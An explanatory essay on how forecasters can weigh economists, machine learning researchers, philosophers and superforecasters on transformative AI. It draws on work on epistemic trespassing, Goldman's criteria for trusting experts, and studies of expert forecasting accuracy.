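# How forecasters should weigh experts from different fields on transformative AI

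## What is being forecast, and why is nobody an expert on all of it?

Forecasts of transformative artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of whether and how soon AI will change the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The people who make them include economists, machine learning researchers, philosophers, neuroscientists, and generalist forecasters with no training in any of these subjects. Their estimates differ greatly.

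The gap between the fields is easiest to see in forecasts of economic growth. Economists who have published estimates mostly expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to growth over a decade, while many people in AI expect growth of 3 to 30 percent a year. The lowest forecast collected in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) is 0.07 points, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the highest is 30 percent, from a simulation by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. After ten years, an economy growing 2 percent a year is about a fifth larger, one growing 3.5 percent is two-fifths larger, and one growing 30 percent is nearly fourteen times its starting size.

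### The terms

The phrase "transformative AI" goes back to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing some other world-changing technology. It could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could itself be the world-changing technology, as with surveillance or autonomous weapons. A system without a humanlike mind might qualify, such as one that only designed new drugs and materials. AI able to do most of the world's jobs would meet the detailed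 definition as soon as it existed, even if no firm used it, but it would not meet the rough definition until it had changed the world.

Explosive growth has a sharper definition. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. The comparison with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. If world output fell from 100 to 70 in a disaster and then climbed back to 91, it would have grown by 30 percent, but the year would not count. Other writers use a lower threshold of around 20 percent growth. One of the debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* calculated that ten years at that pace would produce about 90 years of progress at the 2 percent rate typical of the twentieth century.

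Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and its growth is the usual measure of technical progress. A bakery that sells 5 percent more bread with the same staff and ovens has raised its TFP by 5 percent. If it sells more only because it bought another oven, output per worker rises but TFP may not. The figures above use different measures. Acemoglu's 0.07 points are TFP growth, the 1.5 points at the top of the economists' range are a Goldman Sachs estimate of labour productivity growth, and Epoch's 30 percent is the growth of total world output. These differences explain little of the gap, though. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gave one of their estimates both ways, and the labour productivity figure was only about 50 percent higher than the TFP figure.

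Forecasts also differ in what they assume. A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. For example, a forecaster who says "if AI can do all of a paralegal's work by 2030, law firms will employ a third fewer paralegals by 2035" isn't predicting that AI will get that far. Several well-known growth forecasts are conditional, although headlines seldom mention the condition. The Goldman Sachs figure covers the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18 percent a year by assuming that machines become able to do all work within 20 years. A forecaster who doubts that these conditions will be met soon can accept both numbers and still expect ordinary growth over the next decade.

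A hybrid question is one that the evidence and skills of a single field cannot answer well. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) gives the example of what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which takes palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers to settle. Ballantyne uses the title phrase for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or skills. Whether AI will transform the economy by 2040 is also a hybrid question, and it is harder to handle because experts in the relevant fields have less practice working together.

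### Five questions inside one

A forecaster who says yes to "Will AI transform the economy by 2040?" also has to say yes to five smaller questions. Will AI systems be able to do the work? Will they do it cheaply and reliably enough to be worth using? Will firms and public bodies adopt them? Will that adoption raise total output by a large amount? And will governments let this happen?

The probability of the whole is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier answers were yes:

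P(transformation) = P(capability) × P(cheap and reliable, given capability) × P(adoption, given both) × P(large effect on output, given adoption) × P(no political brake, given all of these)

With invented values of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 80 percent, the product is about 13 percent. Someone who agrees with every value except the effect on output, and puts that at 5 percent, ends up near 1 percent. Two people can therefore agree about AI itself while their forecasts for the economy differ tenfold. The formula is a simplification, since the influence runs in several directions. For example, a government can restrict AI before it becomes capable, and AI that speeds up research can improve later AI.

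**Capability.** The evidence consists of test results, trends in computing power and the judgment of people who build the systems. As of late 2026, capability is rising steeply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above the company's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

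**Cost and reliability.** A model can succeed at a task once in a test and still be too expensive or unreliable to use at work. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The relevant evidence is prices, error rates and trials in real workplaces. Some forecasters include cost and reliability in their definition of capability. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI professionals and others, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) told respondents to count an ability as achieved only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as humans do today.

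**Adoption.** Evidence on how a technology spreads from first availability to wide use (economists call this diffusion) comes from business surveys, law and the history of earlier inventions. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. They also warn against relying on the comparison, because software spreads through the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. But signing up for ChatGPT is easier than changing how a hospital works. As AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) points out, a system that reads scans better than most radiologists still has to get past medical device rules, malpractice liability, insurers' payment codes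 and licensing boards.

**Effect on output.** Wide use of AI need not bring fast growth. If AI drew up building plans in a minute but bricklayers worked no faster, houses would go up only a little sooner. Bricklaying would be the bottleneck, the slow task that limits total output however fast the other tasks become. Economists study such effects with growth models and national accounts, but the accounts don't separate AI's share of growth from other causes. For example, US labour productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, but that total does not show how much of the rise came from AI.

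**Political response.** Governments can license, tax, subsidise or forbid AI, and voters who lose their jobs may press them to act. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but they think this would generally require lasting global coordination despite strong incentives to defect. That is a judgment about international politics, where expertise in growth theory gives no special advantage. The relevant evidence is political history, public opinion and the record of earlier attempts to control a technology.

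Breaking the question up also shows that some forecasters who seem to disagree are answering different questions. Sarma and colleagues note that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, whereas economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. If one person predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and another predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, both may be right.

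### Who has studied what

Six groups do most of the talking. The table gives what each has studied and the questions on which its members are usually outsiders.

| Group | What its members have studied | Where they are usually outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | Growth, productivity, labour markets, the spread of past technologies | What future AI systems will be able to do |
| Machine learning engineers and researchers | How to build, train and test AI systems | Adoption, growth, politics, and the content of most jobs |
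| Neuroscientists and cognitive scientists | How brains compute, how people learn and reason, how to test mental abilities | The cost of AI, adoption, growth |
| Philosophers | Concepts such as intelligence and agency, the soundness of arguments, when to trust testimony | Almost everything that takes measurement |
| Specialists in the work itself, such as nurses, lawyers and programmers | What a job demands and which mistakes are costly | The pace of AI progress, effects beyond their own trade |
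| Superforecasters | Putting accurate probabilities on short-range questions across many subjects | Technical detail on nearly every question |

The usual list of experts leaves out political scientists and lawyers, which is odd because much may depend on regulation. Karger and colleagues partly filled this gap by recruiting AI policy specialists from US think tanks and research institutions.

Machine learning researchers are experts on only part of this subject, though most listeners would take them for experts on all of it. Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of the relevant evidence, and enough skill to interpret it, for a particular and possibly very narrow set of questions. Someone who trains language models may not know how to build robot hands, and neither kind of work teaches anyone what a night nurse does. Karnofsky raised the same difficulty about surveys of AI researchers.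 The path to transformative AI may run through technical problems from several fields, and people answering off the cuff have to guess about the unfamiliar ones. They might be too hopeful about another field's problems, or dismiss as intractable a problem that a neighbouring approach is about to solve. Because the error can go either way, a reader cannot correct for it by shifting every answer in one direction.

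Economists have the corresponding problem. Acemoglu's low productivity estimate starts from other researchers' estimates, published in 2023 and 2024, that AI could affect about 20 percent of US work tasks and that firms would profit from automating 23 percent of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of tasks. Acemoglu is an expert on the step from tasks to national productivity, but most of the result depends on how far AI will have advanced by the end of those ten years, which is outside his field.

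One calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu passes through almost every discipline in the table. They asked when an economy that can build AI workers would grow by more than 30 percent a year. In their simple model output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where A is TFP, which they hold constant, L is the number of workers, human or digital, and K is the stock of capital. Growth passes 30 percent if the hardware that does one person's work costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. To price that hardware they needed to know how much computing a brain does. They took an estimate from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, of 10^15 operations a second, compared it with what machine learning chips delivered per dollar, and got about $15,000 per worker. The required saving rate is then around 20 percent, which Western countries have managed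 in the past.

The result is no more reliable than the least reliable estimate it borrows. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Carlsmith's figure, the hardware would cost $150,000 at the same chip prices, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. The calculation also assumes that AI software can be as efficient as the brain, which is a question for machine learning researchers, and that an AI worker is as productive as an average American one, which is partly a question for the people who do the work.

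### Forecasting as a skill of its own

Someone who mastered all these subjects would still need to turn that knowledge into good probabilities, which is a separate ability that psychologists have measured. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed a tournament, funded by the US intelligence community, in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. A typical question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each outcome and what happened. A person who gives 75 percent to an event that then occurs scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

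Forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so success was not just luck. Political knowledge helped, as did reasoning ability, open-mindedness, training in probability, working in a team, spending more time on a question and revising estimates often. Knowledge of the subject was therefore one of several factors, and the organisers could teach some of the others.

The best performers became known as superforecasters. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of the tournament, and a smaller number earned it later on a public forecasting site. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, summarizes earlier research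 as showing that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own area.

AI systems now have this skill too. The economist Vivalt (2026) writes in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that AI has been doing better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events. In Vivalt's own test, language models read the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and predicted 3,068 results from 39 papers. The models did substantially better than a rule that always guessed zero and a rule that guessed the average effect in other papers.

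All these records come from questions that someone could score. Transformative AI hasn't happened yet, and Sarma and colleagues observe that even people who know AI systems well have no track record of predicting it. Superforecasters do have track records, but on events a few months away, and this question may take decades to resolve.

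## When does an expert's word count outside their own field?

When nobody has a track record, people tend to go by reputation, and a reputation earned in one field often impresses people in another. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for campaigning against nuclear weapons, and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne uses the case of Pauling, who was an expert but not in medicine, to introduce epistemic trespassing.

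### Ballantyne's case for modesty

Ballantyne thinks anyone may investigate another field's questions, but he objects when outsiders answer them confidently. Expertise takes both evidence and the skill to interpret it, and an outsider can lack either or both. An econometrician might be able to interpret AI test results but never have seen any. A machine learning researcher might download the national accounts without knowing how statisticians adjust them for the falling price of computers. A neuroscientist might never have seen data on business adoption and not know how to analyse it.

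Suppose a machine learning researcher is sure that AI will bring explosive growth, but knows that economists have relevant evidence and methods that would take years to master. The researcher has a reason to be less sure, because they reached the conclusion without some of what a reliable answer needs. Philosophers call such a reason higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well someone formed a belief rather than the subject of the belief. For example, a cook who learns that the kitchen scales are faulty should trust the reading less, even though the fault is not evidence about the flour.

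People are often right to ignore available evidence. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic with two reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes hours. After the quick test, the mechanic can reasonably skip the slow one, knowing that the quick one is enough. Someone who accepts that a question is hybrid, however, has reason to doubt that one field's methods are enough.

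Ballantyne considers three defences that experts might offer for making judgments outside their own field. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. That is a good reason to ignore astrologers, but a person has to know a field fairly well before dismissing it. A machine learning researcher who dismisses economics because AI is unprecedented would need to know which parts of growth theory depend on precedent. The second is that evidence from the expert's own field settles the matter, but then it is hard to explain why informed people still disagree. The third, which Ballantyne expects to hear most often, is that skills carry over, so someone clever enough to train a language model can also follow a growth model.

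In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment on how skills carry over to new tasks, boys fired a BB gun at an underwater target. Some had first heard an explanation of how water bends light, and they needed fewer shots to hit the target after the experimenters changed its depth. The new task was very similar to the old one. In a 1991 study, historians and high school students explained a battle of the American Revolution from fragmentary documents. Specialists in American history did best, followed by other historians and then the students. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. When experimenters told middle school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. AI forecasters would make a similar mistake if they extended a trend in test scores straight into national income, or assumed that AI must spread as slowly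 as electricity did.

Ballantyne and Dunning conclude in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that skills are less likely to carry over the further people stray from their own field. The evidence supports this gradual decline better than it supports disregarding experts outside their field altogether. Much of it comes from studies of children, and the historians working outside their period still comfortably beat the students. Scored predictions by out-of-field experts are a more direct test.

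Plato's Socrates found that skilled craftsmen thought their skill made them wise about other important matters too. Ballantyne also cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people who know little about a subject tend not to realise how little they know, because recognising a good answer takes the same knowledge as producing one. Ballantyne predicts from this that many experts working outside their field won't notice their mistakes. If so, an expert's confidence outside their own field is very weak evidence that they are right.

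Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should usually either acquire the missing expertise or give confident answers only to questions that their own field can handle.

### When every expert is a trespasser

Linus Pauling could have left the question of vitamin C to medical researchers, who were equipped to answer it. No single profession is equipped to answer questions about transformative AI. Even the world's best economist has to make judgments about machine learning to give a probability of explosive growth by 2040, and even the best machine learning researcher has to make judgments about economics.

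Experts can partly avoid this problem by making conditional forecasts. Ballantyne counts a claim of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows" as part of the expert's own field. An economist can estimate how much output would rise if AI could do half of all office tasks by 2035, without having an opinion on whether it will. But even a narrower question may be hybrid. How fast an economy would grow after full automation depends on how quickly factories could build robots and power stations, which engineers know more about than economists do.

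Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests that they should never do it alone. An outsider whose answer sounds right to a colleague in the other field has better grounds for it than before. But, as Ballantyne acknowledges, an outsider can't easily tell whether the colleague's views are representative of the field. A machine learning researcher who asked Acemoglu about growth would probably come away with a different impression from one who asked Korinek, though both are prominent economists.

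### Replies to Ballantyne

Neighbouring fields overlap, so an expert who speaks outside their own field isn't necessarily overreaching. An engineer who has spent years installing AI systems in hospitals knows a good deal about why hospitals delay buying them. If an economist's model of adoption leaves out the time it takes to connect a system to patient records, the economist should listen to the engineer's objection. The same engineer has no special insight into how much the world will save and invest. An expert's word should count according to how well their competence covers the particular claim, whatever their department. This principle is most useful for closely related fields, and training neural networks has little overlap with estimating national productivity.

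DiPaolo (2022) thinks that Ballantyne's account misses what is wrong with trespassing. Ballantyne's argument applies to people who recognise that they have strayed outside their field, and many never do. DiPaolo argues instead that trespassing is an abuse of expert authority that neglects the vulnerability of non-experts. Listeners can't check the claim, trust the speaker because of achievements in another field, and can't tell that those achievements don't apply. This explains why it matters more when a famous AI researcher tells a parliamentary committee that AI will double national income in five years than when a cousin says so at dinner. However, DiPaolo's account is about how experts should behave, and it gives listeners little help in deciding whether the claim is true.

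The economics writer Noah Smith makes a more hostile objection in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* Calling people trespassers implies that someone owns the field, and Smith argues that in practice the owners are groups whose members vouch for one another. Smith's main example is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomists, who spent decades building models that bore little resemblance to reality, cited each other's work, won Nobel Prizes and, in Smith's view, gave very bad advice during the 2008 financial crisis. Their influence weakened only when critics took the argument to the public. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat a consensus among growth economists as correct just because they are the recognised authorities on growth. But the best-known of those critics, Paul Krugman, was also an economist, so the example supports listening to people from nearby specialities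 more than it supports listening to outsiders in general.

Other defenders point to outsiders' discoveries. According to *Friend or Foe?* (2024), some significant scientific discoveries would not have happened without trespassers. Smith lists the mathematician John von Neumann's work in economics and the brewer W. S. Gosset's in statistics, and cites a study that asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear that people would wear. Each group came up with more novel ideas for the other groups' gear than for its own. These are good reasons to let outsiders speak but weaker reasons to believe them, since a list of successes leaves out the outsiders who were wrong, and an original idea may still be improbable. A laboratory can try ten strange ideas and keep the one that works, but a forecaster has to judge how likely each one is before anyone has tried it.

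The case for listening to outsiders is strongest on new questions. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts from other fields may have a duty to speak out about the coronavirus in ways that would be irresponsible on vaccination. Early in the pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued publicly for masks against official guidance, and health authorities later agreed. Transformative AI is also a new question, with no settled findings for outsiders to ignore. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but add that outsiders must also know how and to whom to defer. In forecasting, that would mean that a machine learning researcher who predicts 20 percent growth should at least know why most economists don't, and have an answer to their reasons.

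### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Most people who use forecasts need to decide which experts to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who can't judge the subject directly could have good reason to trust one expert over a rival. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the rivals give, how many other experts agree with each, the rivals' credentials and other experts' assessments of their competence, the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

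Suppose an economist forecasts that AI will add one percentage point to annual growth through 2040, while a machine learning researcher forecasts annual growth of 20 percent by then.

A novice usually can't assess the technical claims in a debate, but can notice who answers objections. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman treats that as a sign, though not proof, of greater expertise. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a well-prepared debater will look better than a real expert who debates badly. In a debate across fields, an economist may also have no reply to a point about computing power, and an AI researcher none to a point about bottlenecks, because each point falls outside their training. Contradictions are more useful, since a listener can often spot one without knowing the subject. For example, an economist's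 forecast might assume that AI stays at its 2023 abilities, while the same economist predicts rapid progress elsewhere.

**Agreement.** Counting heads helps only if the heads are partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds that a claim is true. For two experts X and Y who both accept the claim:

new odds = old odds × [P(X accepts it, if true) ÷ P(X accepts it, if false)] × [P(Y accepts it, if X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y accepts it, if X does and it is false)]

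Suppose a listener puts explosive growth at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. Researcher X predicts it, and X is twice as likely to do so if it is coming as if it isn't. The odds become 1 to 2, or 33 percent. If researcher Y's agreement also doubles the odds, the probability rises to 50 percent. But if Y follows X 80 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and the probability stays at 33 percent however many others follow X in the same way.

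AI researchers read the same papers and often work for the same few companies, and economists share models and data, so a poll of either profession contains fewer independent opinions than respondents. Agreement between the two fields should count for more than agreement within one. But an economist who predicts explosive growth may have taken the assumption about AI's abilities from AI researchers, in which case the prediction is not independent evidence about those abilities. Levy adds that all scientists rely on one another, and that it takes inside knowledge to tell healthy reliance from herding.

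A doctorate indicates that established members of a field have checked a person's grasp of its methods and basic facts. An economist's doctorate supports their views on how a given level of AI would affect economic growth, and an AI researcher's supports their views on what AI will be able to do. No institution awards a degree in transformative AI, and neither of these degrees covers the whole forecast.

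An expert's interests are a reason for caution, but a listener can't use them to tell which forecast is closer to the truth. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. In forecasting AI, a machine learning researcher may own shares in an AI company, and an economist may have staked a reputation on a low forecast. A listener can find out about such interests today, without waiting until 2040 to see which forecast was right.

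Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, an ordinary person could not have known whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. People who have seen astronomers predict many earlier eclipses correctly can therefore trust them about that one. Forecasts of explosive growth have no comparable record, because no economy has yet had AI that could do most human work. An economist may have a good record of forecasting next year's growth, and an AI researcher of forecasting next year's test scores, but those are different questions. Even after the event, it may be hard to judge whether a forecast was right. Levy notes that researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered deaths, and mortality is among the easiest outcomes to measure.

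The missing track record also weakens the evidence from agreement and credentials. Goldman answers the sceptic that novices can verify a few experts by their results, then extend trust to the people those experts train and recommend. Nobody has verified those first few experts on growth under transformative AI. Levy goes further, arguing that people use all five sources only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities and distrusts technology companies will find the economist's credentials impressive and the researcher's shares alarming, while someone with the opposite loyalties can go through the same list just as carefully and choose the researcher.

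### From whose claims to how much weight

Levy doubts that novices can tell when experts are speaking outside their field, since that requires judging where fields end and which skills carry over. This is a serious worry when the fields are close, but less so for the step from AI test scores to national income, where the change of subject is obvious. A listener can ask whether the speaker's training covers each claim in a forecast. If a machine learning researcher says that AI will be able to do all remote work by 2032 and that the economy will therefore double by 2035, the researcher's word carries some weight on AI's abilities, but not on what every job involves. The claim that the economy will double needs support from people who study adoption and growth.

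Rewording the forecast helps only if it removes the unsupported claim. According to *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), an expert witness who strays into another field is trespassing even if they add that they aren't speaking as an expert. "I'm no economist, but output will double" has the same problem. "If economists are right that automating this work would double output, it could happen by 2035" avoids it because the speaker leaves the economic claim to economists.

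Ballantyne sets aside the question of how far a trespasser should lower their confidence, so a researcher who goes from 80 percent to 70 and one who goes from 80 to 10 have both followed the advice. It is also unclear how the forecast itself should change. A researcher who becomes less sure of 20 percent growth could move towards the historical 2 percent or towards what most economists expect, or could keep the same central estimate and widen the range to run from 2 percent to 40. Goldman's formula turns an expert's opinion into a change in probability, but someone has to supply the ratios, and the best evidence for those would be a record of how often the expert had been right.

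## Does expertise in one field improve predictions in another?

Outside AI, psychologists and economists have scored many thousands of expert predictions about politics, epidemics and experiments. Some also compared the predictions people made inside their own specialism with those they made outside it.

### Specialists and well-informed outsiders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the longest of these tests and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and they made more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades. Most questions had three possible answers. For example, a country's economic growth could stay within its recent range, rise above it or fall below it.

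Tetlock's experts forecast events both in regions they had studied and in regions they hadn't, so a specialist on the Soviet Union might also answer questions about Canada. Those forecasting outside their specialism, whom Tetlock called dilettantes, were about as accurate as the specialists. Both groups beat Berkeley undergraduates who had read only a short summary of the facts. Knowing something about a subject helped, but the benefit levelled off at roughly the knowledge of an attentive newspaper reader. Further study could even reduce accuracy. The least accurate forecasts came from experts who explained the world by one big idea and were making long-range predictions about their own specialism.

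The economists DellaVigna and Pope later ran a more controlled test, reported in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2017). They had nearly 10,000 online workers press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, and gave 18 groups different reasons to try hard. Some groups earned a few cents for every 100 points, some earned money for charity, and some received comparisons with other workers. The researchers then showed 208 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists the results for three groups and asked them to predict the average score in each of the other 15. The academics' field made no clear difference to their accuracy, and neither did experience of running studies with the same kind of online workers. Academics who had published on a particular motivation, such as giving to charity, predicted its effect no better than the others did. The researchers could rule out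 a benefit of more than about 5 percent of the typical error.

In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, cancer researchers forecast whether other laboratories would get the same results when they repeated published experiments. They did no better on studies in their own specialism than on other studies, and perhaps slightly worse. They gave a probability of at least 75 percent in 63 percent of forecasts within their specialism, compared with 51 percent outside it, so they may have been too optimistic about work that resembled their own.

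In all these studies, the outsiders came from related fields. A Soviet specialist already knows a good deal about how governments behave, and economists and psychologists who study motivation read many of the same papers. A forecaster can conclude from this evidence that an economist who has spent years studying automation won't necessarily predict growth better than one who has spent years studying trade. The evidence doesn't cover how well a chip designer would predict national income.

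### Rank, reputation and past accuracy

Among the academics DellaVigna and Pope surveyed, assistant professors were if anything more accurate than full professors, and the least-cited group was the most accurate. When asked who would do well, the academics had expected the opposite. The senior academics didn't appear to have rushed, since they spent about as long on the survey as the junior ones.

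Past accuracy was a better guide. One of the 15 groups earned 4 cents per 100 points, and a careful person could work out its likely score from the results shown for payments of zero, 1 and 10 cents. People who predicted that score accurately tended to do well on the other predictions, especially if they weren't academics. The researchers used measures like this to pick out the best fifth of the undergraduate and doctoral students, who then beat the academics by 15 percent on predictions not used in the selection. For someone choosing between two economists, a few scored forecasts from each may be more useful than their CVs.

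Averaging forecasts helped more than choosing among forecasters. The typical academic missed the true score by 169 points, while the average of all 208 forecasts missed by 93 and did better than 96 percent of the individuals. Averaging the forecasts of five randomly chosen academics cut the error to 114. Averaging helped because individual mistakes cancelled out, so the gain would be smaller in a group whose members all made the same mistake.

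Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts' reputations predicted their performance. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in subjects such as public health, animal disease and weeds. The participants rated themselves and one another, from 0 to 10, on how well they would answer questions about the workshop's topic. People's ratings of themselves agreed closely with their colleagues' ratings of them (a correlation of 0.85), even though participants in some workshops were mostly strangers who had heard only a minute or so about each person's career. Everyone then answered five to ten factual questions. The people with the highest ratings did not do significantly better than the rest in any workshop.

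However, each workshop had only 13 to 25 participants, and in a group of 20 a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. After participants discussed the questions and answered them again, the higher-rated people were at least marginally closer to the truth in five of the six workshops. Status may therefore still be a weak guide to accuracy. In every workshop, the average answer improved after discussion and ended up about as accurate as the most highly rated person's answers, or more accurate.

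A larger exercise on the Great Barrier Reef had a similar result. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports that the accuracy of 76 participants did not vary clearly with title, age or employer. Those who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often the truth fell inside their ranges.

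### Simple rules and the general public

Tetlock also compared the experts with crude rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. The rules did better than most of the experts, and statistical models fitted to past data did better still.

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), by a group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, repeated the comparison with subjects that social scientists study. In May 2020, 86 teams received three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. They forecast the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams, some of them new, forecast the remaining six months. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with three simple methods: the average of past values, a straight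 line through them, and a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those of the past. They also gave the first task to 802 members of the public.

The social scientists beat all three simple methods on only one of the 12 measures in the first round and on five in the second. They beat the public on four measures. Even compared with the five best forecasts for each measure, a straight-line projection had the smaller error about half the time. The pandemic made the year unusually hard to predict, both for the social scientists and for the simple methods.

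In the first round, teams that used the past data were more accurate than the public, but the roughly half that relied on theory or intuition alone were not. Teams with a member who had published on the topic were more accurate, as were interdisciplinary teams, teams that had entered forecasting contests before, and teams with simpler statistical models. A team's confidence made no difference. The finding about publications is the best evidence here that specialist knowledge helps, and it conflicts with DellaVigna and Pope's result. But the effect was tiny, since all the differences between teams and methods together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. Much more depended on which measure a team was trying to predict.

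For transformative AI, simple extrapolation gives conflicting forecasts. Extending the trend in economic growth gives about 2 percent a year, while extending the trend in AI's abilities gives continued steep improvement. An economist and a machine learning researcher can therefore each say that they are following the method with the better record. If very capable AI would speed up growth, the two trends can't both continue. Extrapolation also can't predict a break with the past. Someone who used it in 1750 would have missed the Industrial Revolution, although they would have been right about most other decades.

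### Knowing the facts and predicting the outcome

Experts have a clearer advantage over the general public, which knows much less than Tetlock's dilettantes did. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public to estimate four numbers about the pandemic (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and a virologist. For each number, people also gave a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the true value.

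| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Public whose range held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

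The experts were more accurate than laypeople on every question, but their advantage varied widely. The typical expert's estimate of the worldwide death rate was off by a factor of two, and the typical layperson's by a factor of nine. On the number of British deaths, the experts were off by a factor of 2.5 and laypeople by 3.8. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test were off by a factor of 3.3, which was hard to distinguish statistically from the experts' result.

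Specialists could already look up early estimates of the death rate among infected people, and Recchia and colleagues think this may explain the experts' success. The number of deaths also depended on when governments would impose lockdowns, whether people would obey them, and what would happen in the winter. Training in statistics or virology helps little with those questions.

Experts were also overconfident in their predictions. On average, their ranges contained 1.8 of four outcomes, while well-calibrated ranges would have contained three. Infectious disease modellers made similar mistakes over much shorter periods. In mid-March 2020, 18 American modellers forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. For 15 of them, the reported number, about 139,000, was above the highest figure they had thought plausible.

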